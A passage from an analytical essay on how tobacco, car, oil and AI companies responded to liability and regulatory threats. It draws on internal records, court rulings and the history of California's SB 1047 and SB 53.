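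The dates alone don't prove that this fear ended the safety work. Cigarette makers had faced potentially ruinous lawsuits since the 1950s, so Liggett worked on its palladium cigarette for more than twenty years under that threat. The first jury verdict for a smoker came in *Cipollone* in 1988, according to *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame*, and Brown & Williamson hired Wigand the year after. The recorded reasons for stopping are stronger evidence than the timing, and in Liggett's case they point to lawsuits and pressure from rivals.

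The dates are evidence against a specific regulatory threat as the cause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plan to regulate tobacco came after all three cases and was still only a proposal when Time's *Tobacco Blues* described it in 1996. Companies had a vaguer fear of regulation much earlier. Reynolds's lawyers taught new marketers that health claims could bring a cigarette under the FDA's authority, and in 1966 Brown worried about Congress as well as juries. But fear of the FDA mostly limited what companies said about their products, while fear of lawsuits also limited what they tried to find out.

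Britain offers a rough comparison because the loser in a British lawsuit usually pays the winner's costs, so smokers there were much less likely to sue. Companies in Britain also denied that smoking caused disease, which suggests commercial or political motives. However, British American Tobacco was Brown & Williamson's parent, so it also worried about American lawsuits. A secret paper from May 1980 proposed admitting that smoking probably harmed a small share of heavy smokers, and referred to the "severe constraint of the American legal position." Reynolds's chief scientist visited the British company's research director to argue against the change, and the company apparently dropped it. This looks more like coordination within the industry than independent firms reaching the same decision.

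Reynolds nevertheless spent much of the 1980s developing Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. Senior management pushed for it, hoping for a large advantage over competitors. Lawyers prepared arguments for why the company couldn't have made it earlier, and told the sales force not to call it safer. Fear of liability could be overcome when managers expected safety work to make money. Premier went on sale in 1988, but smokers disliked it, and by February 1989 shipments were 95% below the initial projections. Reynolds withdrew it that month. The American Medical Association had meanwhile urged the FDA to regulate Premier as a drug-delivery device, so the less toxic product faced the most immediate regulatory threat.

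Tobacco companies faced threats of both liability and regulation over cigarettes that go out by themselves, which start fewer house fires. According to a 1983 British American Tobacco document that Givelber cites, the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work actively on them "for product liability reasons." Cost was another possible motive, since Reynolds estimated in 1988 that new facilities would cost $200–300 million. The industry also blocked federal fire-safety rules. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?*, states could still set their own standards because no federal law preempted them. This is the closest the tobacco record comes to the substitution claim, because companies fought a rule and held back the work it would have required, but the recorded reason for holding back was liability.

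That limits what the tobacco cases can show about regulatory threats. Lawsuits concern products already sold, so a company can lose money by learning how to make its product safer. A proposed standard for future products doesn't create that risk, and a company that expects the standard to pass gains from learning how to meet it. The tobacco cases are a better guide to bills that would allow injured people to sue or require companies to disclose internal research. They may also apply where firms fear that officials will require any safety measure the firms prove to be affordable, a possibility discussed earlier with the formal models.

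Scholars also disagree about how much sidelining the scientists harmed public health. Legal scholars whom Givelber quotes thought unrestricted research could have produced a safer cigarette and saved tens of thousands of lives. Givelber doubts it, because nobody found a way to burn tobacco safely, and low-tar cigarettes proved no healthier the way people actually smoked them.

### Philip Morris and the FDA

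Philip Morris began to change course in the late 1990s, after what *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* calls unprecedented legal losses and plummeting public opinion. In October 1997 the company told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive under some definitions, and promised to stop debating the issue outside court. It later supported FDA regulation, and a law giving the agency authority over tobacco passed in 2009. A severe enough threat of liability seems to have pushed the company towards accepting regulation, after decades in which a milder threat had encouraged denial.

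Soon after 1998, Philip Morris voluntarily began paying for programmes to help young smokers quit. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, used internal documents to show that concern about regulation was the motive. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the company also used trade associations and other businesses to oppose a Massachusetts rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients. This combination of voluntary programmes and political opposition fits the complements claim, provided the programmes helped people stop smoking.

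Critics suspected that Philip Morris wanted a weak federal regulator. *Compromise or Capitulation?* objects that the 2009 law overrides most state rules on tobacco products and requires officials to consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it might create demand for contraband. Companies could use either requirement to challenge new rules in court for years. Rival cigarette makers complained that limits on marketing would protect the lead of Marlboro, Philip Morris's main brand. If so, Philip Morris would have been using regulation to raise its rivals' costs. After years of lawsuits, the company may also have wanted a predictable regulator. It could have had all these motives at once, even if its safety scientists had gained no influence.

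## Car makers' records and court cases

The evidence on American car makers comes mostly from court rulings, regulators' files and White House records. It shows less of what managers told one another in private than the millions of internal papers that tobacco companies had to release. But most of it concerns specific rules rather than a general fear of lawsuits, and in several of the disputes some companies broke with the rest of the industry.

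### The smog case

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution controls for cars, and in buying other people's patents on them. Time reported that the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" such devices as far back as 1953.

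An agreement like this can slow research even if no manager tells an engineer to stop. The companies licensed their pollution-control patents to one another, so a firm that paid to develop a better device would gain no sales advantage, because its rivals could use the device too. California law gave the companies another reason to wait. The state planned to require exhaust controls once it had certified two devices that worked, so the first car maker to submit one would have brought the requirement closer.

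In 1964 California certified control devices from independent manufacturers. The car makers had said they needed until the 1967 models, but they soon announced that they could fit their own controls to 1966 models. Otherwise they would have had to buy equipment from those manufacturers. This suggests that the car makers could have moved faster, and that a stronger threat got their engineers' work into production.

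No trial tested the conspiracy charge, so the case doesn't prove that the companies conspired. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a grand jury investigated for eighteen months before the suit and indicted no one. The two sides then settled with a consent decree, a court order that both accept without a trial. States and cities wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim triple damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The Justice Department kept the grand jury's evidence, which others could obtain only by showing good cause. The ruling doesn't describe what the companies' engineers had wanted.

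Time also noted that the federal government had encouraged car makers to work together on pollution controls. Such cooperation can reduce free-riding, but the smog allegations illustrate the risk that companies may use it to agree to do less.

The decree addressed that risk by barring the companies from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

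### Honda's engine

In 1970 Congress required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. The large American manufacturers said they couldn't meet the deadline and asked for a year's extension, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted in 1973. By then Honda, a motorcycle maker that had only recently started selling cars in the United States, had an engine that met the 1975 limits in EPA tests.

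The CVCC engine burned a lean mixture, with a lot of air for each drop of fuel. Lean mixtures produce less carbon monoxide but are hard to ignite, so Honda's engineers added a small second chamber where the spark plug first lit a richer mixture. The flame then spread to the lean mixture in the main cylinder, and the exhaust stayed hot enough to burn off much of the remaining fuel.

By the company's own account, its founder saw the law as a chance to catch up with much bigger rivals, while its engineers said they were working for cleaner air. The threat of the law served both aims, so it strengthened the engineers' case.

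Honda converted a Chevrolet Impala to answer rivals who might object that it had solved the problem only for small cars. The Impala also met the 1975 limits. But Honda's engine couldn't meet a much tighter limit on nitrogen oxides that Congress had set for 1976, so the rivals were right about at least part of the law.

### Airbags and Standard 208

In 1969, when only about a fifth of motorists wore seat belts, federal officials proposed that cars have passive restraints, equipment that protects people in a crash even if they do nothing. The resulting rule, part of Standard 208, didn't name a technology, but officials had airbags in mind. Albaum (2005), in *Safety Sells*, traces the dispute over the rule through White House papers, public hearings and interviews. Albaum acknowledges a bias, having been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags.

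Ford was the first to begin serious work on airbags, with the supplier Eaton. GM soon overtook it because GM's president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts and backed an ambitious airbag programme. In June 1970 GM offered to make airbags standard in all its cars by the 1975 model year. Officials wanted front-seat protection sooner, by mid-1973. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors challenged the rule in court, but GM didn't join them.

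In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford met President Nixon for about half an hour and complained about the cost of regulation. Nixon told his aides to stop the airbag rule. GM's leaders disagreed about the rule. The chairman, James Roche, then met Nixon and argued against it too, but Cole was more hopeful, telling a White House aide that the technology might be ready by mid-1974 and that he was "taking care of Roche's opposition." In October officials delayed the requirement by two years. GM later said that a passive-restraint rule would cost it another $400 million, far more than lobbying the White House.

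In the meantime, manufacturers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Ford had repeatedly promoted the idea. In one survey, 44% of city drivers with an interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of those whose cars had only a buzzer and warning light. But drivers hated the interlock, and by the time Congress banned it in 1974, Iacocca was among the executives who wanted to get rid of it.

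The public anger was real, although Ford's change of position could look like a search for new objections. The manufacturers also had a serious alternative in laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Officials estimated in 1976 that 70% belt use would save 11,500 lives a year, nearly as many as the 12,100 they expected from front airbags with occasional lap belt use. No US state had passed such a law, so the companies gave up little by supporting one.

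### Did the rule help GM's engineers?

GM's airbag programme shrank when the rule became less certain. The company had planned to fit airbags in up to 100,000 cars of the 1974 model year and a million of the 1975 model year. In June 1973 Cole wrote that GM had put both plans on hold because officials hadn't finished specifying the crash-test dummy. He also asked them to postpone the requirement for 1976 models indefinitely. After officials settled the dummy specifications in August, GM revived the programme on a smaller scale, planning 50,000 cars for the first year and 100,000 for the second.

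Suppliers reacted similarly. By 1975 Eaton and four other suppliers had stopped production work on airbags because they were unsure of demand. One of them, Allied Chemical, didn't expect to start large-scale production without a federal mandate. This supports the standard argument that a credible threat leads companies to act, since people who wanted to build airbags had a stronger case when the rule looked firm.

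But not everyone who worked on airbags wanted the rule. Shortly before he retired in 1974, Cole said that airbags worked as intended, but that he strongly opposed requiring them in every model. A panel of four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and estimated that airbags alone would have saved 18% of those killed, compared with 31% for lap and shoulder belts if everyone had worn them. The insurer Allstate argued that the sample was biased. Even so, the study doesn't fit the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's description of GM as "willing and competent engineers versus callous bookkeepers and money managers."

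Ford grew more hostile as joint research gave way to regulation. Its chief body engineer, Stuart Frey, presented the company's airbag work in 1969 and was warning against the rule by June 1970. The change could reflect united resistance to regulation, but it could also reflect Ford's tests, which had found that an inflating airbag might kill a child standing close to it.

GM sold only 10,243 airbag cars between 1974 and 1976. A Wall Street Journal survey found that dealers had discouraged buyers, and Cole, by then retired, said the company hadn't tried to create demand. A later study for the regulator found that GM had not lacked commitment and attributed the low sales to dealers and to customers' doubts. The oil crisis had also hurt sales of the large cars that offered airbags, and GM said it lost $250 on every system it sold.

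In January 1977, the outgoing transportation secretary, William Coleman, secured voluntary agreements from Ford and GM instead of issuing a rule. Ford would build 140,000 airbag cars over two model years, and GM would have the capacity for 300,000. The companies insisted on a right to withdraw if the government proposed a new rule. Coleman's successor issued one within months, and the planned demonstration never took place. The companies had offered the programme as a substitute for regulation, so the renewed threat of regulation ended it.

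### The State Farm decision

The 1977 rule allowed either airbags or automatic seat belts, which close around people when they get in. Officials expected airbags in 60% of new cars. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently. The Reagan administration then repealed the rule, saying that it could no longer be confident of significant safety benefits because most of the belts car makers had chosen were so easy to disable.

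Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983). All nine justices agreed that officials should have considered requiring airbags alone before abandoning the rule. Justice White wrote in the Court's opinion that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade and lost.

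That description fits the record of lobbying and litigation, but it isn't a finding about what managers or engineers intended. The Court was reviewing whether officials had given adequate reasons for the repeal. It sent the matter back to the agency rather than ordering car makers to install airbags. The agency then adopted a new passive-restraint rule, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

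By the early 1990s driver airbags had proved popular with buyers, and the industry's opposition faded. Passenger airbags then injured children and small adults. GM and Ford had both studied this danger in the early years and had used it to argue for delay.

### The 2019 split over California

Federal law generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can get permission to set stricter ones, and other states can adopt them. *4 Major Automakers Rebuke Trump Proposal With Emission Compromise* (Beene and Natter, 2019) describes the Trump administration's 2018 proposal to cap mileage requirements at a fleet average of 37 miles per gallon from 2020. The administration also moved to take away California's power to set stricter standards. California and 13 other states vowed to keep enforcing tougher rules, so manufacturers might have had to build two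 sets of cars.

Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen opened secret talks with California. They won standards slightly looser than the Obama administration's, which they could apply to cars sold nationwide, according to Davenport and Tabuchi (2019) in *Carmakers, Rejecting Trump Pollution Rule, Strike Deal With California*. The voluntary deal, announced in July 2019, supported annual cuts in greenhouse gas emissions through the 2026 model year, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards*. The EPA called the deal a "PR stunt."

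In October 2019, GM, Toyota and others sided with the Trump administration in the legal fight over California's powers. Fortune (2019) quotes Mary Nichols, California's top air-quality regulator, accusing them of "hiding behind the Trump administration's skirts." GM withdrew from the case in November 2020, weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. By then the chance of defeating California's rules had fallen sharply, while GM's technology can't have changed much since the election.

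The four companies said they wanted regulatory certainty and a single national fleet rather than a "patchwork" of rules. AI companies now make the same complaint about state AI laws. These car makers accepted a stricter standard than the federal one partly because they wanted uniform rules. Their joint statement gave business reasons, so it doesn't show what engineers wanted or whether the dispute gave engineers more influence.

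### When a technical lead is worth defending

A company with a technical lead can profit from a rule that its rivals find expensive. Suppose a rule costs the leader $100 a car and its rivals $300, and car prices rise by $250. The leader gains $150 on each car and the rivals lose $50. Without the rule, a leader that installs the equipment anyway may have to absorb the cost, as GM did with its airbags. Delay in deciding on a rule can also waste the leader's investment. In October 1973 Volvo petitioned for a decision on passive restraints, complaining that it might have to discard work it had already done.

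GM also led in airbags, but only in large cars. It said it needed more work before it could fit them in its smallest models, which the rule would also have covered. This may help explain why GM stayed out of its rivals' lawsuit yet still asked for delays. Honda sold a much narrower range of cars, so one successful engine could make most of the cars it sold comply with the law.

The 2019 split is weaker evidence for this explanation. Toyota had sold hybrid cars since 1997, yet it sided against California. *Four Automakers Stand Firm With California Against a Trump Administration Rollback*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigned for the stricter rules, says that the average emissions of Toyota's fleet had been rising. If so, Toyota had the technology but was selling a mix of cars that made the standard harder to meet. Ford sold a lot of pickup trucks and wasn't an obvious technical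 leader, but it joined the deal.

The same group says the four companies negotiated with California independently of their trade associations. The associations' position was therefore a poor guide to what some of their largest members would accept.

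## Oil company records

Exxon began studying global warming about a decade before governments seriously proposed to limit it. Its records therefore cover years of research under almost no regulatory threat, followed by years under a serious one. If the threat led managers to sideline the researchers, the sidelining should have begun after the threat appeared.

### What Exxon's scientists were for

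InsideClimate News reports that in 1978 Henry Shaw, who led Exxon's new research on carbon dioxide, told his boss that the company needed a respected scientific team that could "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". A planning study that Long (1981), a manager at Exxon's research company, sent to colleagues lists more aims for the scientists: evaluating government research, giving officials good information so that they would be less likely to adopt badly designed policies, and improving Exxon's image. Exxon therefore paid the scientists partly because of possible future regulation.

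Exxon fitted the supertanker Esso Atlantic with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and seawater, to learn how fast the oceans absorb the gas. It budgeted more than $1 million over three years for the project. Another project would have tested old wines for carbon-14, a form of carbon that plants absorb from the air but fossil fuels almost entirely lack. The results would have helped show how much of the extra carbon dioxide came from fossil fuels and how much from cleared forests. Around 1980 the company hired climate modellers from universities, including Brian Flannery.

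*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) describes a briefing in July 1977 at which the scientist James Black showed Exxon's Management Committee a graph implying that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. A company memo from May 1981 estimated 3°C of warming in 100 years, according to InsideClimate News' *More Exxon Documents Show How Much It Knew About Climate*. In 1982 a confidential briefing with a graph of projected warming circulated widely among managers.

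### How accurate the projections were

Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for projections of global temperature and found 16, dated from 1977 to 2003. Exxon scientists produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

The researchers compared the warming per decade in each projection with what thermometers recorded, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as consistent if the difference was within the margin of error. A good climate model can fail this test because its users guessed future emissions wrongly, so a second test compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. If ΔT is the warming and ΔF the added forcing in watts per square metre, the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide is

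3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

Suppose a model assumes that forcing will rise by 2 watts per square meter and predicts 1.4°C of warming, but forcing rises by only 1 and the world warms by 0.7°C. The prediction is double the actual warming, but both pairs of numbers imply about 2.6°C of warming per doubling of CO2, so the model was right about how the climate responds to forcing.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from the same era. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, where 100% is a perfect prediction and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. The Exxon projections averaged 67% and the academic and government ones 69%.

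A projection with wide error bars passes the consistency tests more easily, but the skill scores measure the errors more directly and support the same conclusion. Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, but their method is standard for judging old climate models, and their data come from documents that others can check. Managers in 1982 could know that their own scientists broadly agreed with outside experts, though not that the projections would prove accurate.

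### The cuts of 1982

On June 18, 1982, a memo from Exxon's science and technology department cut that year's budget for carbon dioxide research from $900,000 to $385,000 and set the 1983 budget at $150,000. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s* quotes the memo's author, A. M. Natkin, who thought the smaller sum would be enough to follow the science and answer inquiries. The wine project also lapsed, and Climate Files, an online archive of company documents, reports that Roger Cohen, who ran a theoretical research laboratory at Exxon, cancelled the tanker work in July.

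Garvey (2019), in *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, blames the oil market for the end of Exxon's tanker voyages. Garvey, who had worked on the project, recalls that Exxon was laying off staff across the company when it abruptly ended them. Oil prices fell most sharply later, however. *Exxon to Slash Spending; Oil Prices Blamed* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that the price of a barrel had roughly halved in five months, to about $15. That crash can't explain cuts made in 1982, but it may help explain why Exxon's scientists published no peer-reviewed climate research from 1986 to 1990.

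Even in 1982, a shortage of money only partly explains the cut. Exxon spent more than $600 million a year on research and development, so cutting $750,000 saved about an eighth of 1% of that budget. The slump gave managers a reason to look for savings, but they must also have thought this research was worth little to the company.

The 1981 planning study suggests a reason for the cuts: "There is no near term threat of legislation to control CO2." InsideClimate News traces the cuts to this study, but that overstates the case. The study advised against a larger programme but recommended continuing the existing projects. Its reasons were that those projects already fitted well with the government's research, that skilled modellers were scarce and that the government was unlikely to share the cost of new work. The remark about legislation appears in a separate passage. Still, a programme that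 exists partly to prepare for regulation is easier to cut when nobody expects regulation soon. If that is why the cuts were made, the researchers lost funding because the threat was too weak. The standard argument about regulatory threats would predict this result, which is nearly the opposite of closing ranks.

Dislike of the results probably doesn't explain why managers cut the research, even though the cuts came just as the company's models were confirming the outside consensus. Exxon kept the modelling going and paid to publish the findings, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to bury them. In September 1982 Cohen wrote to Natkin, the author of the June memo, to summarise the modelling results. The State of Connecticut has published that letter among the key documents in its climate case. Exxon scientists and consultants then published three important studies in the mid-1980s,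 one of them through the federal government. The budget for 1985 and 1986 was up to $250,000 a year, more than Natkin had planned for 1983.

ExxonMobil rejects much of the criticism. One spokesman questioned the claim that the company had "curtailed" its research. Another, Alan Jeffers, gave reporters a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and said the archived documents showed "a balanced approach to communicating the risk of climate change." The list supports the company's position for the 1990s and 2000s, but it contains no publications from 1986 to 1990, and Jeffers declined to give InsideClimate News any more budget figures for the 1980s.

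### The campaign after 1988

A serious threat of regulation came in 1988, six years after the cuts. That summer the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun, and politicians in several countries started calling for lower emissions. In August Joseph Carlson, an Exxon public affairs manager, drafted a memo on the company's position. He acknowledged that fossil fuels contributed to warming but recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader to skeptic on climate change research*.

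In February 1989 Duane Levine, Exxon's manager of science and strategy development, briefed the board. *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (Levine, 1989), the text of his talk, gives a fairly full account of the science, including a consensus estimate that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Levine also told the directors that the evidence didn't yet confirm human-caused warming, and that policy could move faster than the science. His precedent was the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which had just come into force after years of industry resistance. He warned that demands for immediate action could lead to "irreversible and costly Draconian steps."

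The oil company records do connect a threat to resistance, because managers named the prospect of regulation as the problem and public doubt as part of the answer. The industry was also organising at the time. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) traces the history of the Global Climate Coalition, which sixteen organisations founded in June 1989 within the National Association of Manufacturers to oppose mandatory emission cuts. It had 79 members by mid-1991. Oil and gas organisations averaged only about 15% of the membership, far less than electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together. Exxon joined in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the American Petroleum Institute had represented all the major oil companies in the coalition from the start.

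The coalition argued that climate science was uncertain, that emission limits would cost too much, and that developing countries should have to cut emissions too. It also lobbied for voluntary measures instead of binding ones, and claimed credit when the Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan relied on them. In December 1995 its own scientists told it in a memo that the main arguments of climate sceptics were wrong. It kept disputing the science, so better technical advice was not enough to change its campaign.

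Exxon's research increased again during this fight. Its scientists published further projections between 1994 and 2003, while the chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly denied that global warming was a certainty. Funding science could also serve the campaign. When Exxon gave $1 million to a climate programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1993, the announcement promised assessments with "realistic representations of the uncertainties". Research and resistance grew together, but studying warming doesn't reduce emissions, so this is poor evidence for the complements claim.

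### BP leaves the coalition

BP quit the coalition in October 1996. Many other oil and car companies followed over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners, but some may have left because they had already got the outcome they wanted. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, exempted developing countries. A coalition official told Brulle that many American firms then assumed the treaty would never be ratified and "turned their attention elsewhere."

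BP had no such reason. In July 1996 the countries negotiating the treaty had endorsed a report that found a human influence on the climate, and the Clinton administration then backed binding limits. BP left the lobby group while the threat of regulation was growing. It later set itself an emissions target and let its business units trade emission allowances, which is closer to voluntary safety effort than leaving a lobby group is. How much credit it deserves depends on whether the cuts cost anything. A company that reduces emissions by selling gas it used to burn off as waste may simply be making more money.

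One possible explanation for the difference between BP and Exxon is that BP, as a British company, thought binding rules were more likely. The Senate could block Kyoto in the United States but had no power over European governments. In the formal models, a higher chance of regulation can make voluntary effort cheaper than resistance. But Exxon also had a large business in Europe, so location can't fully explain the difference.

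The costs may also have differed. Levine's figures show that natural gas releases about 30% less carbon dioxide than oil for the same energy, while coal releases 25% more. A company with a lot of gas to sell could gain from a rule that hurt coal, but that explains the split only if BP expected to gain more than Exxon did. Or BP may have cared more about its credibility. It left after the coalition had joined a public attack on Ben Santer, a climate scientist and a lead author of the 1995 report, and Brulle dates the coalition's first divisions to this period. Comparing two companies can't show which of these mattered, but BP's internal papers might.

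### What the files show about the scientists

The Exxon records make it hard to describe the company's politics as a victory of lobbyists over scientists. Levine, who briefed the board on the political danger in 1989, had come from research. The letterhead of Cohen's 1982 letter names him as director of the company's science laboratories. Also in 1989, Flannery warned colleagues that climate policy would affect Exxon sooner than climate change itself. Decades later he still called the early proposals for emission cuts simplistic. "This isn't like making low-fat yogurt," he told the Los Angeles Times. Either the threat of regulation had led scientists to side with management, or they had never wanted strict rules. Scientists who report bad news accurately are not necessarily advocates for safety inside their company.

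Martin Hoffert, a physicist who worked with Flannery as a consultant, believes the company should have listened to its scientists and backed their research. As an outside academic, he had less to lose by saying so than employees did. Employees who agreed with him may have kept quiet or argued in meetings without minutes.

Company archives are good evidence of what managers knew and when budgets changed. They can also be used to correct people's memories. A former employee wrote in an email published by the Union of Concerned Scientists that Exxon became interested in climate change in 1981 because of a gas field off Indonesia that was rich in carbon dioxide. Company memos show that its climate research began years earlier, though the gas field may have given managers another reason to pay attention.

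Archives are much weaker evidence of influence. Supran and colleagues had 32 internal documents covering 26 years, whereas the tobacco archive holds millions. Nobody can tell from so few documents how often a scientist argued for lower emissions and lost, or whether colleagues stopped raising the subject after 1988.

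## AI developers and the state frontier bills, 2024 to 2026

Several AI developers wrote public letters about California's first frontier bill, and the legislature published successive versions of that bill and the one that followed. Readers can therefore compare what a company asked for with what lawmakers changed, although the letters don't show what lobbyists said in private meetings.

### SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024

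The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have regulated "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included tests for critical harm. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

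From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to find out whether large customers meant to train a covered model, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations.

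State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with three advocacy groups as co-sponsors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded early opposition from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and from a coalition of industry associations. A Reuters report by Nidumolu said that by August Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta had warned the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned openly against it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it, and some employees of AI companies publicly backed it.

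OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks because they are matters of national security. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board but didn't dispute any of the safety measures. Wiener couldn't have met Kwon's objection by redrafting the duties, because it was about which government should impose them.

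In July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood, but proposed detailed changes with replacement text and promised its support if lawmakers made all of them. It wanted companies to decide what went into their own protocols. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a poor protocol would count against the company in court. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

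Lawmakers accepted many of these changes in August. They dropped a planned Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but wasn't certain. It still objected to the checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. Although Anthropic stopped short of an endorsement, it viewed the bill more favorably after the changes, which suggests that its objections to the drafting were sincere.

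The bill still faced opposition after it was amended. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto it. Several Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had become clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems with its underlying design.

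### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, and did not adopt OpenAI's main argument.

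The newsletter thezvi, whose author supported the bill, replied that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. This summary understates the bill, which also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and required developers to be able to shut a model down.

Newsom criticized SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has a similar focus. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That focus is therefore unlikely to have been his decisive objection to SB 1047, and SB 53's lighter duties explain his change of mind better. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports an intense industry lobbying campaign against SB 1047, but we can't tell from the veto message how much that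 campaign influenced him.

### SB 53, signed in September 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on regulating frontier models. It came out in June 2025 and emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put some of the report's recommendations into law.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill after its September amendments. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must follow the framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.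 All frontier developers, including those with less revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The bill does not require the framework or the reports to meet any particular safety standard.

SB 53 was already much narrower than SB 1047, and lawmakers narrowed it further to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, earlier version | SB 53, September 2025 |
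|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Size of developer or model | Model costing over $100 million to train | Developer revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
| Who can change which firms are covered | State agency, with the board's approval | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
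| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |

Other amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The bill also overrode local rules on frontier models.

Anthropic supported SB 53, along with trade unions and many AI safety and consumer groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz did not register a position.

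OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August of that year, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Governor Newsom to have California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. His request, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and was already working with a federal agency on tests of its models, so it would have been well placed to qualify.

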